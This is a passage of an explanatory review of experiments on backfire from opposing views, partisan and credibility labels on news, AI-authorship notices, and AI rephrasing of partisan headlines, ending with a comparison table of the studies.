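An opposing view backfires if it makes people hold their original opinion more strongly. The best-known evidence comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants didn't know beforehand what it would post.

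Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans on a seven-point scale of views on social policy. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. News reports and later papers could also cite a much larger effect of 0.60 points among Republicans who answered every weekly question about the messages correctly. Only 53 Republicans did so, and the estimate assumes that the experiment's effect came from them, so it is another way of expressing the 0.12-point result rather than a second finding.

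Bail and colleagues warned against generalising. Most Americans didn't use Twitter, participants were paid to read messages they might otherwise have ignored, and the researchers couldn't identify what caused the effect. The messages came from political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. Republicans could have been reacting to those elites, or to seeing more politics of any kind.

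If the messengers caused the polarisation, an AI summary could avoid it by explaining the liberal case for a policy in neutral words, without a senator attacking the reader's party. But if seeing more politics was enough to polarise people, a balanced page of search results could polarise them too.

Later experiments have mostly not found a backlash. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested conditions in which a backlash seems most likely, using 958 Americans from a panel that had also shared its web browsing data. It reports "scarce boomerang effects", meaning that little backlash occurred. Bail and colleagues themselves mention two studies that failed to reproduce earlier findings that factual corrections backfire.

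A much larger experiment reduced agreeable content instead of adding opposing content. Researchers recruited 23,377 US Facebook users and, for three months around the 2020 presidential election, showed some of them less content from like-minded sources and compared them with the rest. The title of the resulting paper gives its conclusion: *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. This is reassuring about filter bubbles, but it also suggests that breaking them up may not reduce polarisation.

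The most encouraging result comes from outside the United States. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) exposed people in Türkiye to online news outlets from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more from the outlets they were given, and the researchers found some evidence that their political views became more moderate. The exposure lasted far longer than a single search, or even the month in Bail and colleagues' study. The country could also matter, because people in Türkiye may distrust state-aligned outlets or know few credible alternatives to them, and so could learn more from an unfamiliar outlet.

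Backfire therefore seems possible but uncommon. The risk is a poor reason to leave opposing views out of an AI answer, though it is a better reason to choose carefully who speaks for each side. An answer that represents conservatives with their most inflammatory politician is closer to Bail and colleagues' experiment than one that gives an ordinary conservative voter's reasons.

### Why an unchanged attitude need not be a failure

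Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and Liu found that their labels or rankings changed people's attitudes overall, possibly because the studies were too small. Wu and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect on clicks, or about half a standard deviation between two groups. The health summaries shifted attitudes by half that much, and the researchers in that study had planned for about 400 people per group to detect it. A study of 203 people split between six versions of a page could easily miss a real change of that size.

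The average attitude can also stay the same even when many people's attitudes change. If 20 people out of 100 become more supportive of universal health care after reading a balanced page and 20 become less supportive by the same amount, the changes cancel out. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by measuring the size of each change, regardless of direction. Attitudes moved by 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale in every group, with no sign that labels or rankings made a difference.

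It is hard to tell how much of that movement came from reading, because Wang and Liu's study had no comparison group that did no searching. People moved towards neutral by an average of 0.8 points whichever results they saw, nearly all of it after the first round. Mixed information may have moderated their views. But Wang and Liu had selected people who already had an opinion, and people who give strong answers tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again.

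A balanced page may succeed even if it doesn't change attitudes. A person can learn the best argument against her position, decide that it doesn't outweigh her own reasons, and keep the position while better understanding why others disagree. Stray's objection to training AI never to persuade anyone applies here too, since what matters is whether people had good reasons to change their minds, not whether they changed them.

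In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, people who used the opposing chatbot kept their opinions, but their essays favoured their own side by 15.6 points, compared with 34.8 points for users of the neutral chatbot. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. If it is real, these people could state more of the other side's case without adopting it, which is close to what many supporters of balanced search say they want.

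Few of these studies tested what people had learned. Sharma and colleagues asked participants how familiar they felt with their topic, and ratings rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 5, with no clear difference between systems. But someone can feel familiar with health care policy without being able to explain why others oppose universal coverage. Researchers could ask participants to write out the opposing case and have people on that side judge it. This would test understanding directly, without requiring anyone to decide which way opinions should move.

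Accurate information should sometimes change people's beliefs about facts. If someone believes that vaccines cause autism and believes it just as firmly after reading all of an accurate summary, the summary has failed. Researchers therefore need to measure beliefs about facts separately from value judgements. The health summary experiment instead used a single attitude score, which averaged ratings from harmful to beneficial, bad to good and foolish to wise. A lower score for water fluoridation could mean that a reader had come to overestimate the danger, or had decided that a town shouldn't add anything to the water without residents' consent.

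## Whether labels and side-by-side layouts change how readers judge sources

The case for labelled sides assumes that people judge an article better when they know which way it leans. A label could affect at least three things: how biased the article seems, how credible it seems, and how well the reader spots slant in later articles without labels. It could change one of these without changing the others. Someone who sees "Right" above an article on universal health care might decide that it is slanted but still believe its figures on waiting times. She might also be no better at judging the next unlabelled article she reads.

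Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023), in *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, tested two rival predictions. If labels make readers more sceptical, readers should find an article less credible with a left or right label than with a center label or none. If partisans use labels to decide whom to trust, conservatives and liberals should find an article more credible with their own side's label and less credible with the other side's. AllSides says that center outlets aren't better than others, so it hopes for a third result, in which readers notice the lean, allow for it and keep reading both sides.

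### Labels on single articles

Bruchmann and her coauthors ran two online experiments in the United States with labels from NoBias, which makes a browser extension and funded the research. In the first, 394 people read one of three articles on subjects with little party politics, such as seaweed on Florida beaches. The researchers made every article look as if it came from the Quad City Times, a small regional paper, so that an outlet's reputation couldn't affect the ratings. NoBias's software had classified all three as center, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see a left, right or center label, or no label.

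The labels didn't change how biased people thought the articles were. Liberals found an article less credible with a right label than with no label, which fits the idea that partisans use labels to decide whom to trust. But the overall effect of labels on liberals fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no clear effect on conservatives. Every label also described the source as "very credible", which may have offset any doubts that a left or right label raised.

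The second experiment used partisan articles, for example on a Louisiana abortion law. Participants saw the correct label, a false center label or no label. (The paper gives the starting sample as both 580 and 616, but the analysis used the 533 people who leaned liberal or conservative.) Again, labels had no effect on how much bias people saw. Left-leaning articles seemed more credible with the false center label, scoring 5.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 with the correct label and 4.84 with no label. Right-leaning articles showed no such effect, so this could be a fluke. If the effect is real, it supports Mastrine's complaint that people think center means better.

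People also seemed to find center labels more believable, whether or not they were true. In the first experiment, participants correctly rated the center label on centrist articles as more accurate than the left and right labels. But in the second, they rated a false center label on left-leaning articles as more accurate (5.22 out of 7) than the true label (4.56).

Bruchmann and colleagues then asked how likely participants would be to choose each kind of article if they used labels in future.

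| Participants | Left-leaning article | Center article | Right-leaning article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.55 | 4.99 | 3.73 |
| Conservatives | 4.08 | 5.26 | 5.17 |

Both groups were least interested in the other side. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues found that stance labels led people to click on a wider variety of search results. However, *To label or not to label* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment on news articles in which stance labels seemed to intensify selective exposure, a result closer to Bruchmann's.

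Gao and her coauthors also found that stance labels can make fake news look more trustworthy and less extreme, while credibility labels did little to help people recognise it. One possible reason is that a label such as "conservative" shows readers which side would agree with a false story, so they may take it for one more legitimate viewpoint in an ordinary political disagreement.

### Labels, warnings and highlighted words

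*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues, 2022) compared a left-to-right label with two other ways to alert readers to slant. In the experiment, 985 people in the United States each read a strongly slanted article about abortion or gun laws from Breitbart, HuffPost or The Washington Post, without the outlet's name.

The researchers assigned three aids independently, so a participant could get any combination of them or none. One was a warning, shown first, that began "Beware of biased news coverage". Another highlighted biased words and sentences, with a short explanation when participants moved the cursor over them. The third was a bar after the article that placed the article's source between left and right, using AllSides' rating.

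Participants then rated how fair, impartial, acceptable, trustworthy and persuasive the article was, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score for awareness of bias. Highlighting had the largest effect, with a partial η² of 0.025, meaning it explained about 2.5% of the variation in scores that the other factors did not explain. The partial η² was 0.009 for the warning and 0.003 for the political bar, whose effect could have been due to chance.

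The bar did affect where participants placed the articles on a scale from liberal to conservative. Those who had seen it put the liberal and conservative articles further apart. The label made an article's political leaning clearer without making readers think worse of the article. AllSides could reasonably call that a success, because it says its ratings don't measure quality. But participants put the articles on the correct side of the scale even without the bar, so the label mostly confirmed what they had noticed.

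The label may also have had less effect because participants saw it only after they had read the article and formed an impression. AllSides shows its labels beside the headlines, and a label seen before the article could change how people read it or whether they read it at all.

All the articles were strongly slanted, so the researchers could count any increase in suspicion as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the warning would have made people equally suspicious of a careful, neutral report. If so, it would not have made them better at telling a good article from a bad one. The combined score is also a problem, because someone could rate an article as unpersuasive without noticing its slant.

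### Spotting slant without help

In *Enhancing media literacy* (2025), Spinde, Wu and colleagues tested whether people could learn from bias labels and then recognize bias without them. If labels work only while they are visible, readers will always depend on whoever assigns them. In the first experiment, 470 people in the United States and Britain rated 23 sentences for bias. One group saw yellow highlighting on the sentences that trained experts had judged biased, a second saw highlighting chosen by an AI classifier, and a third saw none. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlighting.

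The researchers scored participants by how closely their answers matched the experts'. Over both stages, the human labels improved scores by 0.42 standard deviations and the AI labels by 0.23 (Cohen's d). The figure for human labels is inflated because the highlighting in the first stage gave participants the answers. In the second stage, when participants had to spot slant without help, human labels improved scores by 0.25 and AI labels by 0.21, though the AI result could be due to chance.

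The experiment dates from November 2021 and used a small classifier that often disagreed with the experts, so a current model might help people learn more. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a participant with a low score may have had a defensible view of what counts as bias.

In a second experiment with 846 Americans, the researchers compared several kinds of label. They highlighted biased phrases for some people and whole biased sentences for others. Some participants also saw political labels showing which phrases were typical of the left or the right. All participants then marked the biased language in an ordinary article about the launch of the James Webb space telescope. People who had seen highlighted phrases did best (partial η² = 0.048, compared with 0.012 for whole sentences). The political labels slightly lowered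 accuracy (0.005).

Yet the political labels had helped while they were on screen. Of the people who saw them, 70.8% correctly picked the more biased of two articles, compared with 62.7% of those who didn't. Spinde and colleagues suggest that the labels may have reminded people of their own loyalties. Another possibility is that the labels taught people to look for party vocabulary, which is little help in judging an article about a telescope.

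### Articles side by side

AllSides shows several articles together, so tests of a label on a single article don't measure the effect of that layout. *Newsalyze* (Hamborg, Heinser and colleagues, 2021) tested layouts in a conjoint experiment with 160 people in the United States. This kind of experiment varies several features of a page at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Participants saw coverage of two events from a set that included a mass shooting in Orlando, an abortion ban in Tennessee and bushfires in Australia.

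One layout copied AllSides by grouping articles according to whether their outlets were on the left, centre or right. Another used the researchers' own software to find the person mentioned most often in the coverage, then grouped articles by whether they portrayed that person favourably, unfavourably or somewhere in between. A third grouped articles by how they portrayed everyone mentioned. Some pages named the groups and explained the sorting, while others used generic labels such as "Perspective 1". The baseline was a plain list, similar to Google News.

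The main question was whether the page had made people want to compare the articles.

| How the page sorted articles | Group labels | Increase over a plain list |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's politics (as AllSides does) | Specific | 21.34% |
| Portrayal of the main person | Specific | 17.80% |
| Portrayal of everyone mentioned | Generic | 17.54% |
| Portrayal of the main person | Generic | 13.35% |
| Outlet's politics | Generic | 8.46% (not significant) |
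| At random | Generic | 6.73% (not significant) |

The AllSides layout did best with its usual labels, but without them it did little better than random sorting. Much of its effect therefore seems to come from the familiar words "left", "center" and "right" rather than from differences readers found in the articles. With 160 participants, though, most of the gaps between layouts are small enough to be due to chance.

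Familiarity may also explain why the layouts ranked differently for the second event people saw. Sorting by the portrayal of the main person then had the largest effect, at 28.12%, compared with 23.54% for the AllSides layout. About 30% of the people who saw the researchers' method found its explanation confusing or too technical, and they may have needed one attempt to get used to it.

Sorting articles by content can reveal disagreements that sorting by the outlet's politics would hide. In an earlier test, the researchers sorted articles about a 2019 deal on the US debt ceiling into three groups. When they sorted by outlet, all three groups presented the deal favourably. When they sorted by content, one group attacked it as hypocrisy and the other two praised it, one for its effect on the economy and one for its effect on the military. The AllSides layout would have shown three labels and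 very little disagreement, much like the October 2026 roundup on Trump's approval rating.

The AllSides layout seems to have made people want to compare articles without clearly changing what they thought of any one article. After each overview page, participants read two articles and rated how fair, trustworthy and biased they were. Seeing the AllSides layout first made no significant difference to those ratings. Only sorting articles by how they portrayed the main person had a significant effect, and it was mild (4.64%).

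Hamborg and colleagues tested a copy of AllSides' layout. They removed photos and outlet names and chose which articles people read. Their page lacked the summary at the top of an AllSides roundup and the editors' selection of comparable articles. In their 2022 experiment, Spinde and colleagues tested AllSides' ratings in a different setting. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to use AllSides itself, so neither can show how regular use of the site would affect readers' judgement.

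### Credibility ratings in everyday browsing

Since bias ratings deliberately leave out reliability, credibility ratings might help people more in judging sources. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested NewsGuard's ratings on people's own computers. In May and June 2020, they encouraged a randomly chosen group of participants to install NewsGuard's browser extension. They surveyed 3,337 US adults before and after, and 968 people also shared their browsing history.

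For three to four weeks, the NewsGuard extension put a green shield beside reliable sites and a red one beside unreliable sites in search results and social media feeds. NewsGuard scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them, and gives sites below 60 a red shield. At the time, CNN and Fox News had green shields, while the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit had red ones.

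On average, the ratings didn't measurably improve the quality of the news people read or change their trust in the media. People with the extension were also no less likely to believe false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect quite small effects. Of those who installed the extension, 94% felt neutral or positive about it, so dislike of the tool can't explain the result.

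A more likely explanation is that most participants had little room to improve. In the weeks before the experiment, more than 65% of those who shared their browsing history hadn't visited any unreliable news sites. Participants also had few chances to see the shields in search, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The exception was the tenth of participants whose news was least reliable at the start. The average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while they had the extension and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version ended. They may have learned which sites to avoid. But Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the group contained only about a hundred people, so the result needs to be tested in a new trial with more people who regularly visit unreliable sites.

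A trial of ratings in ordinary browsing can't show how they work beside an AI answer's sources, where NewsGuard now displays them. People rarely open those sources, but a red shield might still make them doubt the answer. An AI company could also use the ratings to choose sources, which would help readers who never look at the shields.

### When an AI system does the rating

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) compares bias labels with accuracy ratings from a chatbot. In the study, 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw Ground News's bias labels, a second saw the same labels reversed, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict on whether each headline was accurate, and a fourth saw no label.

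All three kinds of label, including the reversed bias labels, made headlines seem more accurate on average. This is odd because even a correct bias label contains no information about accuracy. Perhaps people assumed that someone had checked the labeled headlines. Ground News's labels helped most when they matched the reader's politics, and readers discounted them when they didn't. This supports the prediction that partisans use labels to decide whom to trust.

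ChatGPT's verdicts influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives. Headlines it called accurate got the highest ratings, and those it called inaccurate the lowest. Some of that difference may come from the headlines themselves, since the ones ChatGPT called inaccurate were probably ones people would have doubted anyway. The experiment also didn't test whether the verdicts made people's judgements more correct. Hoq and colleagues report the largest average effect on perceived accuracy for Ground News in one part of the paper and for ChatGPT in another, so the ranking in their title is doubtful.

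### Labels on the AI system itself

An AI system's name can also act as a label. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, or regular government payments to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it.

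Some people read an article that only promoted basic income, and others read a version with arguments on both sides. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount in both versions. A short explanation of generative AI beforehand removed much of this drop. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when few people in Britain used chatbots regularly, and the effect may be smaller now that AI summaries are familiar.

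A warning about partisanship had a larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' position and stay truthful. Before the discussion, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was trained on data skewed towards the opposing party. A stronger version added a photo of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. Other participants saw either no warning or a general notice about bias that AI companies try to correct.

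Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strong warning, a 28% smaller change. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strong warning. Both partisan warnings also reduced ChatGPT's influence more than the general notice did.

This kind of scepticism made people less willing to accept accurate information. The conversations show that people who saw the strong warning resisted by writing more and arguing more, not by dismissing ChatGPT. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

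A reader has good reason to want to know if a chatbot leans against her party, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning described the chatbot as a whole and did not identify which answers were slanted. The highlighting in Spinde and colleagues' experiments was more useful in this respect because it marked particular words that a reader could check.

### Rewording partisan headlines

An AI system could rewrite slanted text instead of labelling it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tried this on the ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning US news channel, that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test. An OpenAI model first replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Among 176 Republicans, this had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed.

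In a second experiment, with 348 participants, the model could rephrase whole headlines in a style closer to that of conservatives. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and they saw less bias. Liberals' trust also rose, by 0.16 points. Participants were somewhat more open to considering the writer's view.

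The rephrasing that produced these gains also made the headlines less faithful to the originals. The new headline turns the original's accusation into a report that unnamed people hold a view, which the writer might not accept as a fair version of the column. When other conservatives compared the original and rephrased headlines, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38.1% of cases, compared with 24.0% for the simple word swaps. The rephrased headline could also mislead readers about the column, which would still be as partisan as before.

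Feroz and Kunst also had AI models imitate the participants. In the first experiment, the Republicans simulated by all six models responded clearly to word swaps that had no effect on real Republicans. In the second, three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. A company that tested its wording only on simulated readers could easily release an ineffective change or reject an effective one.

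### The hostile media effect

Even a balanced text may look slanted to readers on both sides, which is why Stray expected low approval on Gaza. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper described this hostile media effect in a 1985 study of news about the Beirut massacre. A supporter of universal health care might notice how much space a summary gives to taxes, while an opponent might notice how much it gives to people without insurance.

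Feroz and Kunst suggest that readers may be reacting to particular words and framing, which a writer could change, or projecting their political identity onto the text, in which case editing won't help much. Their results fit a mixture of the two, because mild words had no effect but deeper changes of framing did. Strong conservatives also responded about as well as weaker ones, which is hard to explain if identity is the only cause. But the headlines were partisan to begin with, so the study doesn't directly test how people see balanced text.

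Spinde and colleagues' 2022 experiment also used slanted articles. People rated an article as less biased when it matched their politics, and this effect (partial η² = 0.110) was more than four times as large as that of highlighting. None of the three aids reduced the partisan effect. Readers could apparently learn to see more bias in general and still be more lenient towards their own side.

In Bruchmann and colleagues' second experiment, correct labels may have weakened conservatives' impression that the news in general leans left. On a scale from 1 (very conservative) to 7 (very liberal), conservatives rated the unlabelled articles 4.91 on average and the correctly labelled ones 4.45. About half of the articles leaned each way, so an accurate average would be close to 4. This was one comparison among many, so it is only weak evidence that labels sometimes help.

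If the hostile media effect applies to AI answers, people on both sides will complain that a balanced summary is biased, and most of the complaints will come from those with the strongest views. Those complaints don't prove the summary is balanced, because a summary that misrepresents both sides would get them too. Changing the summary to satisfy one side will probably bring more complaints from the other.

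The problem seems manageable when people don't know which company's model wrote an answer. Under that condition, both sides mildly approved of the balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' test. But people using ChatGPT or Grok know whose model they are using, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a reputation for partisanship could make them resist even accurate answers. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

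### The experiments compared

All effects are differences from a group without the intervention.

| Study | Intervention | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruchmann and colleagues, first experiment | Left, right or center label on neutral articles | 394 (352 analysed) | Perceived bias and credibility | No effect on bias; liberals found right-labelled articles less credible |
| Bruchmann and colleagues, second experiment | Correct label or false center label on partisan articles | 533 analysed | Perceived bias and credibility | No effect on amount of bias; false center label made left-leaning articles more credible |
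| Spinde and colleagues, 2022 | Warning, highlighting or political bar | 985 | Combined score for awareness of bias | Partial η² of 0.009, 0.025 and 0.003 (last not significant) |
| Spinde and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | Highlighting by experts or AI | 470 | Spotting biased sentences unaided | d = 0.25 and 0.21 (AI not significant) |
| Spinde and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Labels on biased phrases or political phrases | 846 | Spotting biased sentences unaided | Biased phrases helped (partial η² 0.048); political phrases slightly harmed (0.005) |
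| Hamborg and colleagues | Articles sorted by outlet's politics or by portrayal of the main person | 160 | Desire to compare articles | Up 21.34% and 17.80% with specific labels |
| Aslett and colleagues | NewsGuard credibility ratings | 3,337 (968 with browsing data) | News quality, trust and false beliefs | No average effect; better news quality in the lowest tenth |
| Hoq and colleagues | Ground News bias labels or ChatGPT accuracy verdicts | 1,000 | Perceived accuracy of headlines | Bias labels helped most when they matched readers' politics; ChatGPT influenced all groups |
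| Wang and colleagues | Notice that ChatGPT wrote an article | 3,861 | Perceived accuracy | Down 0.163 points out of 5 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Strong warning that ChatGPT favours the other party | 2,144 across four groups | Change in a mistaken belief | 28% smaller |
| Feroz and Kunst | Milder words, then deeper rephrasing | 176, then 348 | Conservatives' trust in MSNBC headlines | No effect from milder words; up 0.37 points out of 7 from rephrasing |
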